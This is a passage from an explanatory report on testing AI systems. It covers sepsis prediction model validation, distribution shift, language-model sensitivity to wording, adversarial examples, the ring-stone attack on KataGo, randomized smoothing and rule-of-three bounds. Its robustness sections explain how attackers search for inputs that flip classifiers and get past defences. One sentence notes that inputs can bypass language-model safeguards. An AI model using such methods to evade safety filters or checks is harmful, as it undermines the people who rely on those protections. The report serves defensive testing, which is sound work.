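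In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores that came before doctors had ordered any relevant test or drug, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to add something to what doctors know.

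False alarms remain a problem, largely because of base rates. Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. It then raised no alert for 96% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of the patients it flagged in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common in Cleveland. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that used another's threshold could have had far more or far fewer alerts than it wanted.

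The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, although doctors may well have recognised many of the rest without help.

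Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, examined how the definition of sepsis, which Epic and its critics had disputed, affects a model's measured performance. They scored the same predictions, for 198,494 visits to nine Boston-area hospitals, against three official definitions. The AUC was 0.94 for the definition used in American hospital quality reports, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the definition public health officials use for surveillance. Any comparison between two sepsis models is therefore doubtful unless both studies used the same definition.

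The Boston results also contain a milder version of the pneumonia problem. Two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those admitted to the hospital. Telling these two groups apart has some value, since staff don't know in advance who will go home, but a doctor on a ward should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

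A model's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model without retraining at three other hospitals in the Boston area. Using the highest relevant score for each patient, they got an AUC of 0.86. When they tested at each hour of the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues had also scored individual predictions and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 over similar periods, so the 0.62 may partly reflect the lack of retraining and the hour-by-hour comparison. Still, the hourly measure is closer to nurses' experience, because they have to respond to alerts as they come.

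### Changes over time

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), based on doctors' reports, arrive a week or two late, and Google hoped to produce estimates sooner. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that together matched best. They tested the model on a later flu season they had held back, and the correlation between its estimates and the official figures averaged 0.97.

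The model then missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, outside the usual season. Google rebuilt it, and it began to overestimate flu. David Lazer and colleagues showed in 2014 that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, it estimated more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC did.

The trouble arose partly because the engineers were matching 50 million candidate terms to only 1,152 data points. They removed obvious coincidences, such as searches for high-school basketball, which also peak in winter, but the model was probably still detecting winter as well as flu. Lazer and colleagues also suspected Google's changes to its search page, which had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses. If these suggestions led people with a cough to look up flu more often, a given number of searches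 would indicate less flu than before. Testing the model on one held-back later season could not have revealed this problem, because Google had not yet made the changes.

Comparing Google's model with a simple projection from the CDC's own out-of-date figures would have exposed the problem much sooner. The projection had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for the model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data were useful as long as someone kept correcting the model against real cases.

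Sudden changes can also overwhelm the staff who use a system. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% as the pandemic began, while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the increase was appropriate because the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses at Michigan found the alerts unmanageable and the hospital paused them.

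Slower changes are easier to miss. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a Covid X-ray model with an AUC of 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which extended to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not fully explain the drop.

### When familiar scores are a good guide

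There is solid evidence that good results in familiar conditions often carry over to new ones. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a photograph collection, following the original method as closely as possible. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the best models on the old test were nearly always the best on the new one. Two years later, John Miller and colleagues found the same close relation between accuracy on old and new data, known as "accuracy on the line", across many other changes in data.

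The old test often works for choosing between models, but it is much less reliable for predicting how many errors the chosen model will make. A buyer who can tolerate errors in 10% of cases gains little from picking the best of five models if even that one will be wrong in 20%.

Underspecification can make even the ranking of models by their scores on familiar data unreliable under new conditions. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately produced underspecification by training several networks on the same data while penalising them for relying on the same features. They conclude that scores on familiar data can't identify the best model for new conditions without a further assumption, though their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training causes this problem.

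The relation between accuracy inside and outside the training conditions is most likely to break down when the training data reward a shortcut. Zech and colleagues created such data on purpose in their experiment, and the subset of X-rays in which Salaudeen and colleagues found the relation reversed seems similar. The relation is also of little help in choosing between models with nearly equal scores, such as copies that differ only in their random seed. Miller and colleagues found that it was weak for tissue slides from different hospitals, where staining and scanning vary. A ranking is more trustworthy if it has already held across several sites like the buyer's own.

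### From past records to a live trial

The cheapest test uses records that the developer already has. Developers usually set aside test cases at random, which puts the same hospitals and months on both sides. They should hold back whole hospitals and the most recent period instead. With data from five hospitals from 2021 to 2025, a developer could train on four of them up to the end of 2024 and then test on:

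- those four hospitals in 2025, to see the effect of time
- the fifth hospital up to 2024, to see the effect of place
- the fifth hospital in 2025, to see both together

The developer then repeats this with each of the other hospitals held out, since any one hospital may be unusually easy. All of a patient's images must go on the same side of the split. The results should include a separate AUC for each hospital, because a pooled figure can hide the problem that Zech and colleagues found.

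The next step is external validation at the buyer's own site, with the model and threshold fixed in advance. The number of ill patients matters more than the total. A common rule of thumb is at least 100, and Indiana's 39 left the AUC uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction. If the system fails, retraining it on local data may make it usable. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that scored only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere and 0.75 after local refitting. The refitted model then needs its own test on cases not used in the refitting.

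Testing a language model outside its training conditions means using material written after training ended, because old test questions may have been in the training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new school maths problems to match a popular public test set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost very little.

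The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody sees its output. Dutta and colleagues ran one in Boston for five and a half months, storing a score for each patient every 15 minutes. A silent trial reveals practical faults that may not show up in old records, such as lab results that arrive too late to be useful. The hospital can count how many alerts each ward would have received and how many would have come before doctors acted. Hiding the alerts also keeps them from affecting which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders antibiotics and a culture, so a visible alert that prompts those orders can help make the patient count as a case, and the alert then appears correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which took place after the alerts had gone live.

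The trial has to last long enough to include enough cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis system that its developers built with 1,746 emergency visits from late 2023 and then tested on 754 visits in May and June 2024. Those six weeks included 139 sepsis cases. If such a system caught 70% of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, and the result would not show how well the system works during the winter flu season.

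A silent trial can't show what people will do with the output. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the three language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used their usual methods. They often left out important details or didn't take up a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a test that gives the model the full scenario can't show whether they are.

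The last step is therefore a prospective trial, which follows new cases while people use the system, preferably with a randomly chosen comparison group that goes without it. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran one in 2019 with Epic's first sepsis model, on 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth. Doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warning for about half of the patients. Those patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks, compared with 22.5.

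The trial was small, but it suggests that a model with a poor AUC in Michigan could still help patients in Cleveland. Emergency patients may be easier for the model to assess than patients on the wards of a large specialist hospital. The pharmacists may have mattered as much as the model, since they could follow up on the antibiotics themselves. A hospital that used the same warning without involving its pharmacists would have no trial evidence that it helps.

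## Testing how easily the system breaks

A trial on live cases shows how a system handles the inputs it receives, but not how small a change to any of them would have changed its answer. The X-ray tool flags images that score 0.30 or more, so it might flag a cancer at 0.31 but miss the same cancer in a slightly darker copy of the image.

A system that handles scanner noise and typing errors well may still fail against a fraudster who keeps trying until something works, so testers have to check for both accidental errors and deliberate attacks.

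### Ordinary variation and deliberate search

Suppose software that checks identity documents wrongly accepts one forgery in 1,000. A forger who submits a single document has a 0.1% chance of getting through. For one who makes 5,000 independent attempts, the odds are very different:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

A tester who tried 300 random forgeries would see no failures 74% of the time, and might well report that the software is sound.

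A real forger will probably need fewer than 5,000 attempts, because the forger can learn something from each rejection about what to change. A forgery that works once can also work again. If copies of one successful forgery make up half of the forgeries a bank receives, the software will accept more than half of the total, even though it still accepts only one in 1,000 random forgeries.

To find out how the software would fare against someone trying to make it fail, testers have to search for failures themselves. Their report should say how many attempts or how much computing the search took. It should also say what the testers could see, since failures are usually easier to find when the system shows its exact score than when it shows only "accepted" or "rejected".

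### Tests that need no answer key

Testing how a system handles ordinary variation takes many cases, and labelling them is expensive. Testers can often avoid labelling by giving the system two versions of the same input and comparing the answers, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. Some changes to the input should leave the answer unchanged, and others should move it in a known direction.

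Take 1,000 unlabelled X-rays and make a darker copy of each, with a change so small that no radiologist would read the copy differently. Suppose the tool flags 150 of the originals and 150 of the copies. That looks perfectly stable. But when the tester compares each image with its own copy, 30 have lost their flag and 30 have gained one, so 6% of the decisions changed. In each of those 60 pairs, one of the two decisions must be wrong, because the patient either has cancer or doesn't. The tool therefore made at least 60 errors in 2,000 decisions, and the tester knows this without knowing which patients are ill. In general:

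error rate over both versions ≥ share of pairs that change ÷ 2

Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a tool that never flagged anything would pass it. The tester should therefore also make changes that ought to affect the output. Software can paste a simulated tumour into 200 of the images, and the tool's score should then rise. If it falls on 24 of them, a radiologist should look at those 24. For a loan model, the tester could raise an applicant's income and check that the credit score doesn't drop.

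Someone who knows the field has to decide which changes are harmless. For example, mirroring a photo of a cat is harmless, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which would be a medical finding in a real patient.

Random changes to tabular data can easily produce unrealistic people. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes a tool that first learns how the columns are related, so that it won't invent married teenagers if the training data contain none. It then trains a decision tree to imitate the black box and spreads the test cases evenly over the tree's branches, so rarely used branches are tested as much as common ones. The tool can also make pairs that differ only in sex or race, like the paired job applications. Because it aims for realism, it may leave out the kinds of unusual applicants who sometimes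 apply in real life, but users can override the patterns it has learned.

Many language models give different answers to exactly the same request. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read customer comments and listed the main themes. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent of the models that returned enough valid answers, but its lists still differed between identical runs by 0.616 on a scale where 0 means no change. A tester should therefore also submit the original wording twice. If 8% of answers change when the same wording is resubmitted and 12% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about four percentage points.

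### How much wording matters to language models

Language models used to be extremely sensitive to wording. Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored 45 percentage points higher with its best prompt than with its worst, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Newer models' average scores vary much less with wording, but many of their individual answers still change.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning and set the models to give their most likely answer, to avoid random variation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 got 76.3% right in the original wording and 73.7% on average over all wordings. But for 21% of the questions, changing the wording changed whether its answer counted as correct, incorrect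 or not attempted.

Small changes to a question can alter many of a system's answers but hardly move its average accuracy, because gains and losses cancel. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant sentences to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, so a pathologist who asked the same question in two ways could get two diagnoses.

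Some kinds of change do lower the average. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied harmless changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy lost to the most damaging change of each type, in percentage points:

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, odd spacing and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
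| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it would probably do better in normal use. The test may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions. Typing errors, which real users make, reduced both models' performance the most.

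The order and labelling of the options can matter too, at least for small models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that decide whether to flag a piece of text. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered the false alarm rate of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, from 26% to 4% on one benchmark, but raised its miss rate from 6% to 46%. A company that changed the layout of its prompt could turn an overcautious filter into one that misses nearly half of what it should catch.

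Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. A scoring program that checks for "B" may mark "the second option" wrong, although it means the same. Across 12 prompt templates, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

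That is a strong argument against many older results, but it is about averages. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers by hand, and 73% of the questions got the same grade under all 12 templates. They take this as a sign that wording has little effect. But the grade changed at least once for the other 27%, in line with what Faghih and colleagues found.

There are signs of improvement. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, the smallest Qwen 3 model gave conflicting results on 48% of school maths problems, while the largest, with about 50 times as many parameters, did so on 16%. Letting the models reason before answering reduced these conflicts but didn't eliminate them. *SecJev* (2026) describes a family of small models for computer-security decisions that changed fewer than 5% of their answers when questions were paraphrased and fewer than 3% when the options were reordered.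 In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded moral dilemmas. However, ten dilemmas are too few to distinguish a model that changes 2% of its answers from one that changes 20%.

The model that handles one kind of rewording most reliably may not be the most reliable with another. *FormInv* (2026) reports that when testers reversed the order of a comparison in a maths problem, GPT-4o never failed, while Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time. When they replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet 6%. Some of these tests used only about 25 problems, so the figures are uncertain. A buyer should still collect the wordings that its own staff or customers use, and measure the share of questions the model gets right in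 every wording. This share is the worst-case accuracy defined at the start of the report, with N(x) as the set of wordings tried.

### Why a tiny change can flip an answer

An attacker can deliberately change an input to make a classifier get it wrong. A greyscale image of 10,000 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, each from 0 for black to 1 for white, so it is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer. To make an adversarial input, the attacker starts with an image that the classifier gets right and changes its pixels just enough to move it across the nearest border into another region.

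The distance is easy to calculate for a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. With w for the list of weights and b for a constant:

distance to the border = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose each of the 10,000 weights is 1 or −1, and an image has a total of 50. Then ‖w‖ is √10,000 = 100, and the border is 50/100 = 0.5 away.

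An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a weight of 1 by 0.01 and brighten every other pixel by 0.01, and nobody would notice. All 10,000 changes push the total in the same direction, so it falls by 100, from 50 to −50, and the answer flips. Random noise of the same size moves the total by only about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, because most of the changes cancel. A tester could therefore try random noise a million times without seeing a failure.

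Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, and no simple formula gives the distance from an input to the nearest one. Many small changes to an input can still add up to a large change in the network's score. An attacker with access to the network can calculate which changes lower the score fastest, and an attacker without access can often find them by submitting variations and observing the answers. People can also create inputs that bypass the safeguards of language models.

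### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which developers find adversarial inputs during training, label them correctly and train the network on them too. The network then does much better against the attack that produced them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that passing such a test shows only that one particular attack failed to fool the network. An attacker who knows about the defence will use a different attack.

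In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and broke six of them completely and one partly. Most of the nine made it harder to calculate the direction in which the score falls, for instance by adding random steps or steps with sudden jumps. These defences looked strong because the usual attacks relied on that calculation and failed. But the border where the system's answer changes was still nearby, and Athalye and colleagues crossed it by estimating the direction in other ways.

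*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut an attacking program's success rate from 91% to 16%. The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch against the improved network. Most of its successes came from a weak point that the old attacker had never used.

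### Go programs that beat champions and lose to a trick

The best Go programs should be good candidates for a system that nobody can break, because they are far stronger than any human, their opponents can only place stones or pass, and they train by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze a copy of it and trained a second program solely to beat that copy. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often fell only one move before it lost the stones.

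The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker is otherwise a weak Go player that amateurs can beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

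KataGo's developer began training it on positions from the attack in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker against the defended program, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Testing the fix with only the original attacker would have missed this weakness.

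Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: more training of the same kind, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a new program built on a different type of network. The table shows how often attackers trained against each program won:

| Program under attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
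| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the attackers differed in training method and duration. The defences did help, as *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the same group, reports that finding new attacks took more computation against the defended programs than against the undefended KataGo. Deeper search also gives a program some protection. The new attacker that won 81% of games when its opponent examined 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attack's win rate against the December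 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions.

But none of the three defences stopped a fresh attack. The attacker with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat. Most successful attacks still used a ring of stones, with small differences in its size or the stones inside it. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings, whereas a human who has seen one can handle the others. Another attacker found a new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of games this way when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

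Changing the type of network didn't help either, so the network type probably isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because games between copies of the same program may never expose a weakness they share.

They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little effort. A vendor can therefore truthfully say it has fixed a reported attack even though the system is still easy to break. The buyer should ask whether anyone retrained or redesigned the attack after the fix, and how long that took.

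### What randomized smoothing can guarantee

Some researchers have tried to get out of this cycle by proving that no small change to an input can alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues describe one such method, randomized smoothing, which works on a network of any size or design because it only requires running the network many times.

To classify an image, the software makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The amount of noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that turns a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common answer stays the same for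 every change to the image smaller than

radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With noise of 0.5, a top probability of 0.9 and a runner-up at 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28:

radius = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and if an attacker moves the image slightly, the new cloud still largely overlaps the old one, where the network mostly gave the same answer. In the worst case, the border between answers is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, a move of 0.4 lowers the top answer's probability only from 90% to 68%, and it takes a move of 0.64 to lower it to 50%.

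The software has to estimate p_A cautiously from a limited number of copies. If 90 out of 100 copies agree, p_A could be as low as 0.775 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.38. If 90,000 out of 100,000 agree, the radius is about 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. If the cautious estimate of p_A is one half or less, the software gives no guarantee for that image.

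A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to an image. An attacker could change one pixel value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a typical colour image for such a network. Each value would then change by 0.42 of a level, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

The guarantee also lowers accuracy, because the network has to classify noisy images. With noise of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' network classified 67% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for the same type of network without smoothing. For 49% of the photographs, the answer was correct and guaranteed up to a radius of 0.5. Reaching a radius of 3 required noise of 1.0, and only 12% then had a correct answer with that guarantee.

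Many changes fall outside any such radius. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value, so the total change is large although the picture looks the same. Rotating the image or taking it on another machine has the same effect. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes noise that follows the ways similar images differ, in an attempt to bring more of these changes within the guarantee. Text is harder, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers guarantees for the image in a prompt but leaves the words to future work.

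A wrong answer can also have a large radius, because the theorem guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. If a network labels every X-ray marked "portable" as pneumonia, smoothing may certify that mistake. An attacker can sometimes alter an image so that the network's answers on the noisy copies split evenly and the software declines to answer. This wouldn't get a forged document accepted, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause delay.

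*LipNeXt* (2026) also objects that a guarantee with even a 0.1% chance of being wrong is unsuitable where security is critical, and it develops networks whose guarantees don't depend on chance. For most buyers, that 0.1% is probably less of a problem than other weaknesses, because an attacker who can shift or crop the picture doesn't need to find a rare false certificate.

### How often anyone searches

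If it takes a specially trained program to find these failures, they may hardly ever happen outside a laboratory. KataGo's history supports this view. The program came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring trick until the team looked for it in 2022.

After the trick was published, other players used it to beat several other top programs, including some whose code is secret. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo and plays worse than an amateur, but it won 6.1% of its games against one other strong program and 3.5% against another. An attacker can thus develop a method on a system that anyone can download and then use it on one whose code nobody outside the company has seen.

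Whether people will search for ways to break a system depends on what they stand to gain. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic that machine learning would struggle most where people have a reason to subvert it, as in fraud detection and cyberdefence. It also advised considering how much harm a temporary failure would do. Rangers may still catch a poacher who evades the system for a week, but a single failure in combat can be catastrophic.

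By this standard, the X-ray tool mainly needs tests of ordinary variation, because patients gain nothing by hiding their own tumours from it. If an insurer used the same software to approve payments for cancer treatment, a dishonest clinic could profit by altering images until the tool flagged them. The insurer would need testers to try this before a clinic did.

The testers' costs give a rough estimate of the risk of fraud. If they needed €500 of computing to find an altered image that gets through, and each false claim pays €2,000, the insurer should expect fraud. If they needed €50,000, a clinic would have to get more than 25 false claims paid before anyone noticed to make a profit. The estimate is useful only if the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt to it, because a dishonest clinic will have both advantages if the payments are large enough.

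## How much risk a clean test result rules out

Suppose a tester has the hospital's language model write letters from 300 past X-ray reports, and doctors checking the letters find none that omits or changes a finding. The model's true failure rate may still be above zero. A model that gets one letter in 200 wrong would write 300 correct letters in a row 22% of the time.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of test cases. If the cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another no more likely, then:

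chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

If all 300 letters in a test are clean, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a higher failure rate would have written at least one bad letter in more than 95% of such tests. The probability that this model's rate is below 1% also depends on what the tester knew about the model beforehand, so it may not be 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/300, or about 1.5%.

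Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 30 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 10%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, which rules out a risk above about 1.8%, but the old agent's known risk was only 0.15%. Showing that the new agent was no worse would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

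Demanding a perfect score also rejects many good systems. The table shows how many cases it takes to bound the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence, and how often a system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74% |
| 1 | 474 | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 97% |

The tester has to choose the row before the test. Someone who plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test to 474 cases gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

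### The police test's clean searches

The new face search software for the British police returned nobody in 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, at any threshold of 3052 or higher. The rule of three puts the false positive rate at 3/3,914, or 0.08%, at most. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, so if all of them were for people not in the database, up to 19 a month could return the wrong person.

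That figure is too optimistic, because the searches weren't independent. The images came from 401 volunteers, so each face appeared about ten times, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will often resemble them in another. If all of a person's searches succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 401 independent cases, and the bound would be 0.75%, or 187 searches a month.

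The true figure is probably somewhere in between. At a much lower threshold, where the software did return wrong people in 5.0% of searches, the National Physical Laboratory gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the standard error would have been √(0.05 × 0.95 / 3,914), or 0.35 points. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent searches, so the test contained about as much information as 3,914 × (0.35/0.6)², or roughly 1,300, independent searches. If the same holds at the higher threshold, the bound is 0.23%, or 58 searches a month. The same calculation for the laboratory's test of the older software suggests slightly more overlap.

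The laboratory found the clean range by looking at the scores, and the highest score for a wrong person was 3051. The 3/n bound still holds for a threshold just above that score, although choosing a threshold after seeing the results often invalidates a bound. If a share p of all such searches would score above some value, the highest of n scores falls below that value only if all n do, which again has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ.

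The size of the database makes a bigger difference, because each extra photograph is another chance of a resemblance and the police database is about 100 times as large as the test's. If every comparison carries the same small, independent risk, a rate of 0.08% in the test becomes about 8% in the real database, or nearly 2,000 searches a month. The actual rate may be far lower, especially at a threshold well above 3051, but this test can't rule out 8%. The laboratory also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, which scored as high as true matches. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of the software, but a database of 19 million photographs will contain some twins.

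According to the government's *Summary*, other evidence will also inform the choice of settings, and the service's results will be monitored in use. Both are necessary because a test of this size is not enough on its own.

### The cost of checking many groups

A tester who wants a bound for each group needs enough cases from each. Twenty groups of 300 make 6,000 cases, but each of the 20 bounds then has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the tester can apply the usual correction for multiple comparisons, which allows each group 0.25%:

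cases per group = −ln(0.0025) / 0.01 ≈ 600

That makes 12,000 clean cases, 40 times as many as a single overall bound of 1% requires. Adding groups mainly raises the total rather than the number of cases per group, since even 200 groups would need only about 830 each.

Only patients with cancer can show whether the X-ray tool misses cancers. If one outpatient in 100 has cancer, finding 600 cancers in each group requires testing about 60,000 patients per group. If a group supplies 60 independent cancer cases and the tool misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate for that group is about 5%.

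### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago. One common requirement allows flight-control software a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

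Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could get around the problem by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

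Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about once every 90 million hours. Without independence, it could be as often as once every 100 hours. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A hospital that uses two AI models to check each other should expect the same, particularly if the models learned from similar data.

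Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should conclude who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions:

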